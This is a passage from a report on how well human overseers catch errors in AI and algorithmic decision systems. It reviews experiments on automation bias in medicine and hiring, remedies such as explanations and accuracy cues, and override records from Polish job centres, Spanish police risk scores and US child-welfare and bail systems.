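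Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnosed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The generic system still shifted overseers' choices towards the people it favoured, so an auditor who saw overseers reject some 45% of a system's strongest recommendations might overestimate their independence.

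The shift is clearest for nationality. Participants with the generic system chose fewer Italians, and the change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when choosing alone. The fair system did not remove this bias among German participants, who could override the system to suit their own preferences.

The results on gender are less clear. Participants choosing alone favoured women, and those with the fair system showed no preference. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version of the study, reports that the generic system turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report more cautiously describes both systems as reducing gender discrimination, and finds a reversal against women mainly among male participants. The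 generic system probably moved choices towards men, but it is less certain whether it moved them past equal treatment overall.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. Most saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one banker. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A sample of 13 volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but the interviews suggest that some overseers would knowingly accept a biased output.

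The payment scheme complicates the main result. The generic system predicted performance better than the fair one (about 92% accuracy against 85% in banking), although the researchers measured this without separate test data. A participant who rejected the generic system's discriminatory advice could therefore lose money. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for overseers whose pay depends on performance and who have no instructions on fairness, which describes many real recruiters.

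Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not, which matters for anyone who surveys overseers.

### Doctors given wrong advice by earlier systems

Medical experiments usually have a clearer right answer, so they better show whether people notice errors. Most of the older ones simulated the AI. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the result the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

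A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 cases with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless features of the blood vessels. Both studies grouped the readers by experience.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Scans with a false AI finding rated clear, read without AI | The same scans rated clear, read with AI |
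|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but very experienced readers of mammograms still misread more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Very experienced readers of brain scans were unaffected, though with only 30 readings per group, that result could be partly due to chance. The mammogram study compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the fall in accuracy may reflect the loss of good advice. The brain scan study isolated the harm better because it compared the same cases with and without AI.

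Clinicians in another study mostly ignored the AI's advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with it, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. Five experts had scored every drug for every patient, from 0 (a poor choice) to 1 (the best choice).

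Clinicians averaged 0.357 alone and 0.356 with advice, while the simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself. Wrong recommendations lowered the clinicians' score to 0.299, and right ones raised it to 0.384, though not significantly. Their confidence was practically the same in all three situations, so they did not seem to notice when they did worse, and their confidence would not have helped anyone find the bad decisions.

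Jacobs and colleagues also found that clinicians who were "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. But the clinicians more familiar with machine learning tended to be less accurate and more confident. A hospital that treated overrides as proof of good oversight would have credited the less accurate clinicians. These findings are limited because the researchers recruited participants through social media over two days, and participants rated their own familiarity.

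The harm from wrong AI advice must be weighed against the benefit of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below their unaided level. In a crossover experiment, forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of 200 knees, with and without AI, and the researchers modelled when the advice would correct a clinician and when it would mislead one.

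### Trials with language models

Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

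Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. So the planted errors seriously reduced the physicians' accuracy, but they probably still got most of those cases right.

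Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used real errors made by GPT-4. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges below include cases where the model's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

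| What the radiologist saw | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

When the model gave a plain diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, radiologists rejected roughly 70% of its wrong answers and accepted most of its right ones. They did far better than participants in the mammogram study. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis did not always lead to a correct one, because a radiologist could replace it with another wrong diagnosis. The model alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

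Primary care physicians also did well in a study of skin conditions that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the tool was wrong. Among laypeople, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

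Evidence from real clinics is also fairly reassuring. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how many errors doctors would have caught.

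These models are all older than today's best ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this also gives overseers less practice at spotting them.

### How to judge a remedy

A remedy for automation bias can work by helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones, or just by making them more suspicious of everything. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *w* of cases. A remedy raises the rejection rate for wrong outputs by *x* percentage points and for right outputs by *y* points. If every rejection of a wrong output corrects it and every rejection of a right output spoils it, the remedy reduces the total number of errors only when

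*w·x > (1 − w)·y*

In the Pakistani trial, half of the flawed group's recommendations were wrong, so *x* only has to exceed *y*. In the invented benefits office, the software is wrong in 5% of cases, so *x* has to be more than 19 times *y*. General suspicion can therefore look successful in an experiment with many errors but do harm in an office where errors are rare.

### Changing when people see the advice

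People defer less to an AI's advice when they are asked to decide before seeing it. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians and laypeople both deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, and explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians.

In an experiment on matching faces, delaying the advice or showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but participants also disregarded more correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Deciding before seeing the advice therefore seems to make people override both correct and incorrect advice more often. It also takes time, and the caseworker could do it for fewer than half of her claims.

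A forced pause takes less time. Thirty seconds on each of 90 claims would add up to 45 minutes, a tenth of the caseworker's day. But these experiments provide little evidence that it works. Spitzer and colleagues made radiologists spend at least ten seconds on each case, but they applied the minimum to every group, so their trial cannot show whether the minimum had any effect. A pause also gives the caseworker no new information if the screen shows only a score.

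### Explanations and confidence scores

Explaining AI recommendations has had mixed results. In the antidepressant study, wrong recommendations did the most measurable harm when they came with a short list of the patient features behind them, lowering accuracy to 0.262 from 0.357 with no advice. Explaining a wrong recommendation was therefore not enough to protect clinicians from it. The experiment does not show that this format is worse than the other kinds of explanation, which did not differ significantly from it.

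A trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in December 2023 tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites it as evidence that transparency can backfire, because the accuracy of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw biased predictions with explanations. But biased predictions without explanations lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so the explanations do not appear to have caused the decline, although they did not prevent it. Unbiased predictions with explanations raised accuracy by over four points. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is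 communicating.

Step-by-step reasoning did best in the radiology trial, raising accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues credit it with helping radiologists spot flawed advice, though in their figures, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis with little explanation. The main difference was that they accepted more correct ones.

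The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the plain answer. The reasoning format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, but a stricter analysis, limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant benefit. The list of five diagnoses clearly made people worse at overriding the model's errors, perhaps because a long list looks complete and discourages them from thinking of a sixth possibility.

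Information about accuracy looks more promising. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged from game show transcripts whether contestants were lying. When people did not know how accurate a poor AI adviser was, they did worse with it than they would have done alone, but their performance recovered once they learned its accuracy. A good adviser helped whether or not they knew its accuracy, so disclosure raised correct overrides without an obvious downside. However, this information describes the system as a whole, and an office that learned its software was less accurate than its caseworkers would do better to stop using it.

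Overseers of a mostly reliable system need to know which outputs to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families produced the ratings.

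Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them. The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from correct overrides. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. But a cue that varies from case to case could at least help physicians judge which advice to doubt. The scores in the antidepressant study could not do this, because the researchers gave the top recommendation a predicted success of 70% to 80% whether it was right or wrong.

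A related approach is to withhold doubtful outputs. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explored using a second model to suppress predictions that were likely to be wrong for certain patients, and found that this can improve joint performance. The knee researchers' model of when advice misleads could serve the same purpose. Withholding requires less effort from the overseer than any other remedy, but the filter also removes some good advice and doesn't help the overseer catch confident errors that pass through it.

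### Training, feedback and time

Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from language models when they had also received such training.

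A simple warning can make people perform worse. In an image-classification experiment, participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. This result weakens the case for the least demanding reading of the AI Act's rule on automation bias, under which an on-screen message might be enough.

People may learn more from seeing their mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were shown the right answer after each round. Within a few rounds, they had begun to match their reliance on the model to its accuracy. But Johann Laux, a critic of the AI Act's rule, found that people did not learn to disregard poor advice over repeated rounds. Learning evidently depends on conditions such as prompt, unambiguous feedback, which few workplaces offer. A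 caseworker who wrongly stops a benefit may not find out until an appeal succeeds months later, and will never find out if the claimant doesn't appeal. An office could supply feedback by mixing old claims with known outcomes among the new ones, though this would take some working time.

Overseers who have too little time need more, but more time does not guarantee that they will catch errors. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or twelve and a half minutes each, which is as long as the caseworker would need for a proper check. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses still gave the model's wrong answer in most cases. Neither trial varied the time, so they don't show how many more errors people would have missed in five minutes. According to the medical education review, people defer more when an output is harder to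 verify, which suggests that extra time helps most when the overseer has something to check the output against.

### Rewards for being right

Holding overseers accountable for outcomes should encourage them to check. Experiments usually use money as a stand-in for accountability, but it is a weak substitute. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes studies, one with 310 American participants and six questions, in which people could decline to answer. AI advice made them less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers earned a reward. In a benefits office, the equivalent of declining would be sending a claim back for more evidence, which is often the best response to a doubtful score.

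The Joint Research Centre's participants also earned more for better choices, but the AI's advice still did not help them choose better. If the payments had worked as intended, they would have pushed people towards the generic system, because it predicted performance better. Rewarding outcomes can only improve the outcomes the employer measures. If a bank measures loan repayment but not discrimination, making its overseers more accountable may lead them to discriminate more.

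The Global Privacy Assembly's advice to judge overseers on diligence avoids that problem, but none of these experiments tested that advice. A test would need to compare people who must justify their reasoning with people who are held accountable for the result, and measure separately how often each group rejects correct and incorrect outputs.

### What laboratory participants do not risk

The caseworker can lose her good standing by rejecting too many outputs, but nobody in these experiments risked a job, had a daily quota to meet or needed a signature from an irritated superior. In terms of the earlier calculation of when an overseer will act on a doubt, participants faced almost no blame and could override the AI with very little effort. If they let an error through, it was therefore most likely because they did not notice it or were not sure about it.

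The results therefore help estimate one factor in the invented example with 10,000 decisions, the share of examined errors that the overseer notices, which the example sets at 50%. If she matched the radiologists who rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, and nothing else changed, she would stop 17% of all errors instead of 12%. The experiments provide no comparable figures for her authority or her willingness to use it.

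These experiments may not give an upper limit on how often overseers notice AI errors. Participants know that no real patient or applicant will suffer, so some may take less care than they would at work. On the other hand, participants see far more errors than most overseers do and have not already reviewed dozens of files that day.

A few experiments come closer to testing whether people who notice an AI error also refuse to follow it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists, with no manager watching, first classified breast images and then chose what to do for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainees often classified the image correctly anyway, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. The opposite pattern, a wrong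 classification with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. They may have checked the AI's grading less closely, or seen the error but felt less entitled to change it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants to record privately whether an output is wrong before deciding what to do about it. A random half would also have to defend each override to someone who controls their pay. If both groups recorded the same number of errors but the group that had to defend its overrides made fewer of them, the difference would measure how much fear of a superior suppresses refusal.

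## Override records and staff accounts from working systems

Evidence from working systems comes mostly from logs of how often staff changed an output and from what staff tell researchers, because nobody plants errors in the claims that real caseworkers review or gives them the right answers afterwards. Logs can cover every case but rarely show why someone accepted or rejected an output. Staff can explain their reasons in interviews, but researchers hear only from those who agree to talk.

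### What an override rate can show

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, each either right or wrong, and overseers override 20 of them. The override rate is 2%, but very different results could produce the same rate.

| Wrong outputs | Overrides that were right | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | None to catch | 20 |

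In the first office, oversight was perfect. In the second, the overseers corrected ten errors, a tenth of the total, but changed ten correct outputs to wrong ones, so the office made as many wrong decisions as it would have without them. In the third, every override did harm.

The number of overrides does set an upper limit on how many errors overseers corrected. If an auditor knows from other evidence that at least 100 of the outputs are wrong, 20 overrides corrected at most a fifth of them. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence that oversight is failing when the system is known to make many errors. If the system's quality is unknown, an auditor can conclude little from the rate.

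To find out more, an auditor has to redo a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the system's output or the overseer's decision. In the second office, 90 of the 980 accepted outputs are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about nine of them, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in 10,000. If an auditor found no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. The auditor would also need to check the overrides.

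Users may agree with a system frequently because it is usually right, so frequent agreement does not prove automation bias, although people often treat it as proof. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendation.

Levitina argues for continuously and rigorously assessing whether human control is effective. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hirvonen and Westerling argue that legislators should concentrate on mandatory quality management in public administration. A routine sample check would serve both proposals and catch errors whether or not the overseers caught them.

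### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. The program followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. But like the overseer of an AI system, the counsellors who used it received a recommendation and had the power to change it.

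The program used the answers to 24 questions. It took eight from existing records, such as the person's age, sex and education, and the counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from lists. The program then awarded points for the answers and compared the total with fixed boundaries to assign a profile, which nobody could appeal against. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third profile, roughly one in three people, lost access to the regular programmes, and few job centres offered the alternatives.

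Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. About half (49.3%) had done so at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a rate of just under 1%, and another published figure is below 4%. These figures may cover different periods, but all are low. With 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, a rate of 0.58% would mean one or two changed profiles per caseload.

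The program's accuracy is unlikely to explain this. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that it failed basic methodological standards. The data were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. Ministry documents show that officials wanted about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and adjusted the formula to produce those shares. They later changed the targets to 70% and 15%.

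None of this shows how many individual profiles were wrong. But if even 5% were, changing 0.58% of all profiles could have corrected at most an eighth of the errors.

The rules made changing a profile more trouble than accepting it. Counsellors could accept a profile, even a bad one, without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

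Counsellors also had little time. One understaffed job centre handled 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, or seven to eight hours of interviews. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. If a justification took three minutes to write, it would have lengthened the average case by more than half.

Counsellors also had unclear instructions. The ministry wanted standardised decisions but left the final decision to staff. Its handbook allowed them to change a profile if they sensed that an unemployed person's attitude didn't match their answers. This was of little help to a counsellor who distrusted the formula rather than the person.

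*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) later used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm still rarely overrode it. The study found that their reluctance depended on context, including ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, working conditions and managers who discouraged changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time, but also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

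In many job centres, the program's result in effect determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. They all used the same program, so automation bias caused by its design cannot fully explain the difference. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on Polish counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training on automation bias would address only a small part of these influences.

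The 0.58% also leaves out counsellors who influenced the result without formally changing it. The program's list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, and one counsellor told the researchers that she entered "too much competition" when a person's main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the program calculated. When a counsellor did this through the answers she entered, the log would show an accepted recommendation, although she had decided the outcome.

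The Polish record therefore shows that formal overrides were rare, but not that counsellors had no influence. Their hidden influence did not necessarily help the unemployed person, who could not see which answers the counsellor had chosen. By making it harder to disagree openly, the ministry may have encouraged staff to express disagreement through the answers they chose, where reviewers would find it harder to detect.

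Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the program ineffective and potentially discriminatory, even though counsellors had the power to change profiles. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified the data the program used, and the government abolished the program the following year.

### Police risk scores in Spain

VioGén is a Spanish police system that estimates how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Like the Polish program, it uses a fixed statistical formula.

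In the version of VioGén used until 2025, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to both Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. Officers therefore had only part of a formal oversight right. There is a good argument for allowing only increases, because leaving a woman in danger without protection usually does far more harm than protecting someone who did not need it. But police have limited resources, and an overestimate they cannot correct may take protection away from someone else.

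Officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 thesis, so it predates the questionnaire introduced in 2019. Elsewhere Eticas gives the figure as 95% of officers, which would be a different finding. Eticas concludes that officers treated the score as more than a recommendation and let it decide for them.

That may be true, but the figure does not establish it. Officers could not lower a level they thought was too high, so the 95% includes an unknown number of cases in which they disagreed. The remaining 5% is also more than eight times the Polish rate. The two rates are little help in judging which country had better oversight, because the systems, the errors and the rules for changing an output all differed.

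Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the scores more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This fits the Polish evidence on time pressure, though Eticas gives no figures for the size of the effect.

Outsiders have had trouble checking whether the levels were right. Eticas, an algorithm auditor, offered the Interior Ministry a free confidential audit, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then worked from public records and interviews with a foundation that supports survivors. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a *New York Times* article republished by The Star, reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness. Victims interviewed for the article rarely knew that an algorithm had played a role in their cases.

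A new version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the officer makes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. The officer bases it on the available information and professional experience, following the protocol's rules. The instruction also abolishes the lowest of the five risk levels, "not appreciated", partly because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks.

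By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million VioGén assessments of over 831,500 women. With that many cases, the ministry could compare later assaults on women whose risk level an officer had raised with those on similar women whose level stayed the same. The comparison could mislead, though, because a higher level brings more protection. If an officer was right to raise the level and the protection prevented an assault, the override would look unnecessary.

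Individual deaths are even harder to interpret. The Madrid regional government has called for a review of VioGén-2's protocols because three of the last four women killed there had a low risk rating. But in 2021, 87% of active cases in Spain were at the two lowest levels. With so many women rated low, most killings could come from that group even if the score predicts risk fairly well. Four deaths also cannot show whether officers had grounds to raise the rating. Someone would have to read the files and ask what each officer knew at the time.

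The Basque police use a different scale, the EPV-R, which has 20 questions and a maximum of 48 points. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, officers must ask at least 12 of the questions, including six of the most predictive ones, and judges receive the result in every case. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) reports that the result has been part of Basque court proceedings since 2010.

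A judge who disagrees with the EPV-R can order more or less protection than its score suggests without changing the score, so a log of changed scores would miss the most important decisions. She may also know things that the questions do not cover. In one case of gender-based violence, the risk tool did not take into account that a man stalked his victims by walking around their house and ringing the entryphone. A judge who heard about this could see a danger that she might miss if she relied on the score.

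### Allegheny County's faulty scores

The best field evidence that overseers can catch errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for the family. For some time the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so the score was sometimes too high or too low.

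Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been, so they could identify wrong outputs without relying on the overseers, which the Polish and Spanish records do not allow. They found that staff had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so the staff were not just ignoring it. Staff were also less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

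This is encouraging for the hypothetical caseworker, who also needs a supervisor's signature, because it suggests that the requirement need not make overrides impossible. But Allegheny's staff had an advantage over her. They had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, so they could notice when the score did not fit the other information.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the software should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and the study does not show how often staff noticed such errors. Staff tended to resist faulty scores but did not catch all of them.

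Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions in Allegheny County for racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was nine points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations. Staff who always followed the algorithm could not have narrowed the gap, though the smaller gap does not prove that they made better decisions about individual children.

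### Overrides that made decisions worse

Other field studies support Green's objection that people tend to override in the wrong cases. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire someone with a poor result over someone with a better one, but those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If the managers had been spotting something the test missed, their recruits should have done at least as well as other managers' recruits.

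Length of employment matters to a company that pays for recruitment and training, but it is only one measure of a good hire. The study also compares managers' average results, so some individual exceptions may have been good. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that managers generally overrode the test because they knew better. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment with merchants in the automotive industry and likewise concluded that companies should reconsider how much override power they give staff.

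Bail decisions are harder to study because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court if released. The outcome is therefore missing for the people the judge thought most dangerous. Similar defendants came before stricter and more lenient judges more or less by chance, so Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) used the lenient judges' cases to help estimate what defendants detained by the strict judges would have done if released.

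They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking recent events.

An average across all the judges would have hidden that second group. A court that banned overrides because most of them were bad would also lose the good ones. It could instead regularly show each judge their own results and ask those who did badly to override less often. But it would need many overrides per judge to tell skill from luck, and restricting judges' discretion raises questions of judicial independence that accuracy figures cannot settle.

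Overrides can also lead to unequal treatment of people with similar scores. In 2011 Kentucky made release without money bail the default recommendation for defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants with a moderate score than for white defendants with a similar score. A total override rate would hide this difference, so courts should report separate rates for each group, and for overrides that are harsher and more lenient than the recommendation.

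The Allegheny result is compatible with these studies. Allegheny staff faced some scores that were plainly faulty and had other information to compare them with, whereas the managers and judges mostly overrode scores that worked as intended. Staff can be good at noticing a malfunction and still do worse than a working system on ordinary cases. An office might therefore want to make it easy to report an output that does not fit the file, but ask for a stronger reason when an overseer weighs the same facts differently from the system.

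### What staff say about refusing

Benefits software should have an overseer with "actual power to intercede", in the words of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025). Staff are well placed to say whether they have that power, especially when the obstacle is a manager's remark that no log would record.

In interviews with Allegheny hotline staff, Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how far staff relied on the tool, as did their knowledge of the case and their beliefs about what the tool could do. This complicates the county's good results, because even staff who often resisted bad scores were not free to judge cases only on their merits. The interviews cannot show how many more errors staff would have caught without the pressure.

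A two-year study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, examined a child-welfare agency where the law required caseworkers to use algorithms for decisions such as choosing foster carers and setting the carers' pay. The caseworkers had no statistical training and found the tools impractical and frustrating. Caseworkers who must use a tool may still have the power to reject its output, but they could easily think they don't.

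AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in European welfare services, reports that caseworkers must regularly adapt their work to new systems, often while their tasks and responsibilities are also changing. This matters for oversight because a caseworker who no longer assesses claims herself gets less practice at the skill she needs to challenge an assessment.

National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Among those whose employers used software to rate how much care patients needed, 69% said the ratings did not match their own assessments. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The figure also doesn't show whether nurses were free to change the ratings they disagreed with.

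When Poland's government evaluated its own profiling program, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. These results are more convincing because the government would have preferred favourable ones. But the answers came from job centres as a whole, and a director who answers for an office may not know, or want to report, that the counsellors are afraid to change a profile.

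Who answers a survey can greatly change its result, as an invented example shows. A union emails 10,000 members to ask whether they fear discipline for overriding an AI system. Of the 800 who reply, 480 (60%) say yes. If only 20% of those who did not reply share that fear, the figure for all members is about 23%. A software vendor that surveyed staff chosen by its customers could be just as far off in the other direction. A large number of replies does not solve this problem, but a random sample with a high response rate would reduce it.

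Staff can answer honestly and still be inaccurate, as participants were when the Joint Research Centre asked how far they had relied on the AI. They may report specific events more accurately than general habits, so a survey could ask whether they disagreed with an output in the past week, whether they changed it, and what happened next. It should also ask separately whether they are allowed to override the system and whether they expect trouble if they do, because the hypothetical caseworker would truthfully answer yes to both.

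Fear of punishment can stop staff from overriding a system even if no manager has ever punished anyone for it. If everyone in an office believes that overrides lead to bad appraisals, nobody will override, and the fear will look unfounded because personnel records will show no such appraisals. An employer could test for this effect by telling a randomly chosen half of its teams, in writing, that overrides would not count against them, and then comparing how many known errors each half corrected.

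The paperwork is easier to measure, because most case-management software could record how long it takes to accept or reject each output.

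## Official inquiries into overseers who did not or could not refuse

Public inquiries can sometimes show what senior managers knew about a bad system or why they kept it running, because they can compel officials to testify and hand over emails and legal advice. Logs and interviews seldom show this. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which republished the Commission's overview of its findings.

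### How Robodebt calculated debts

The Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, under several names from 2015 to 2019. Its software spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the year's fortnights, a simple calculation that did not involve AI. But people still had to decide whether to trust the output, as they did with Poland's profiling program.

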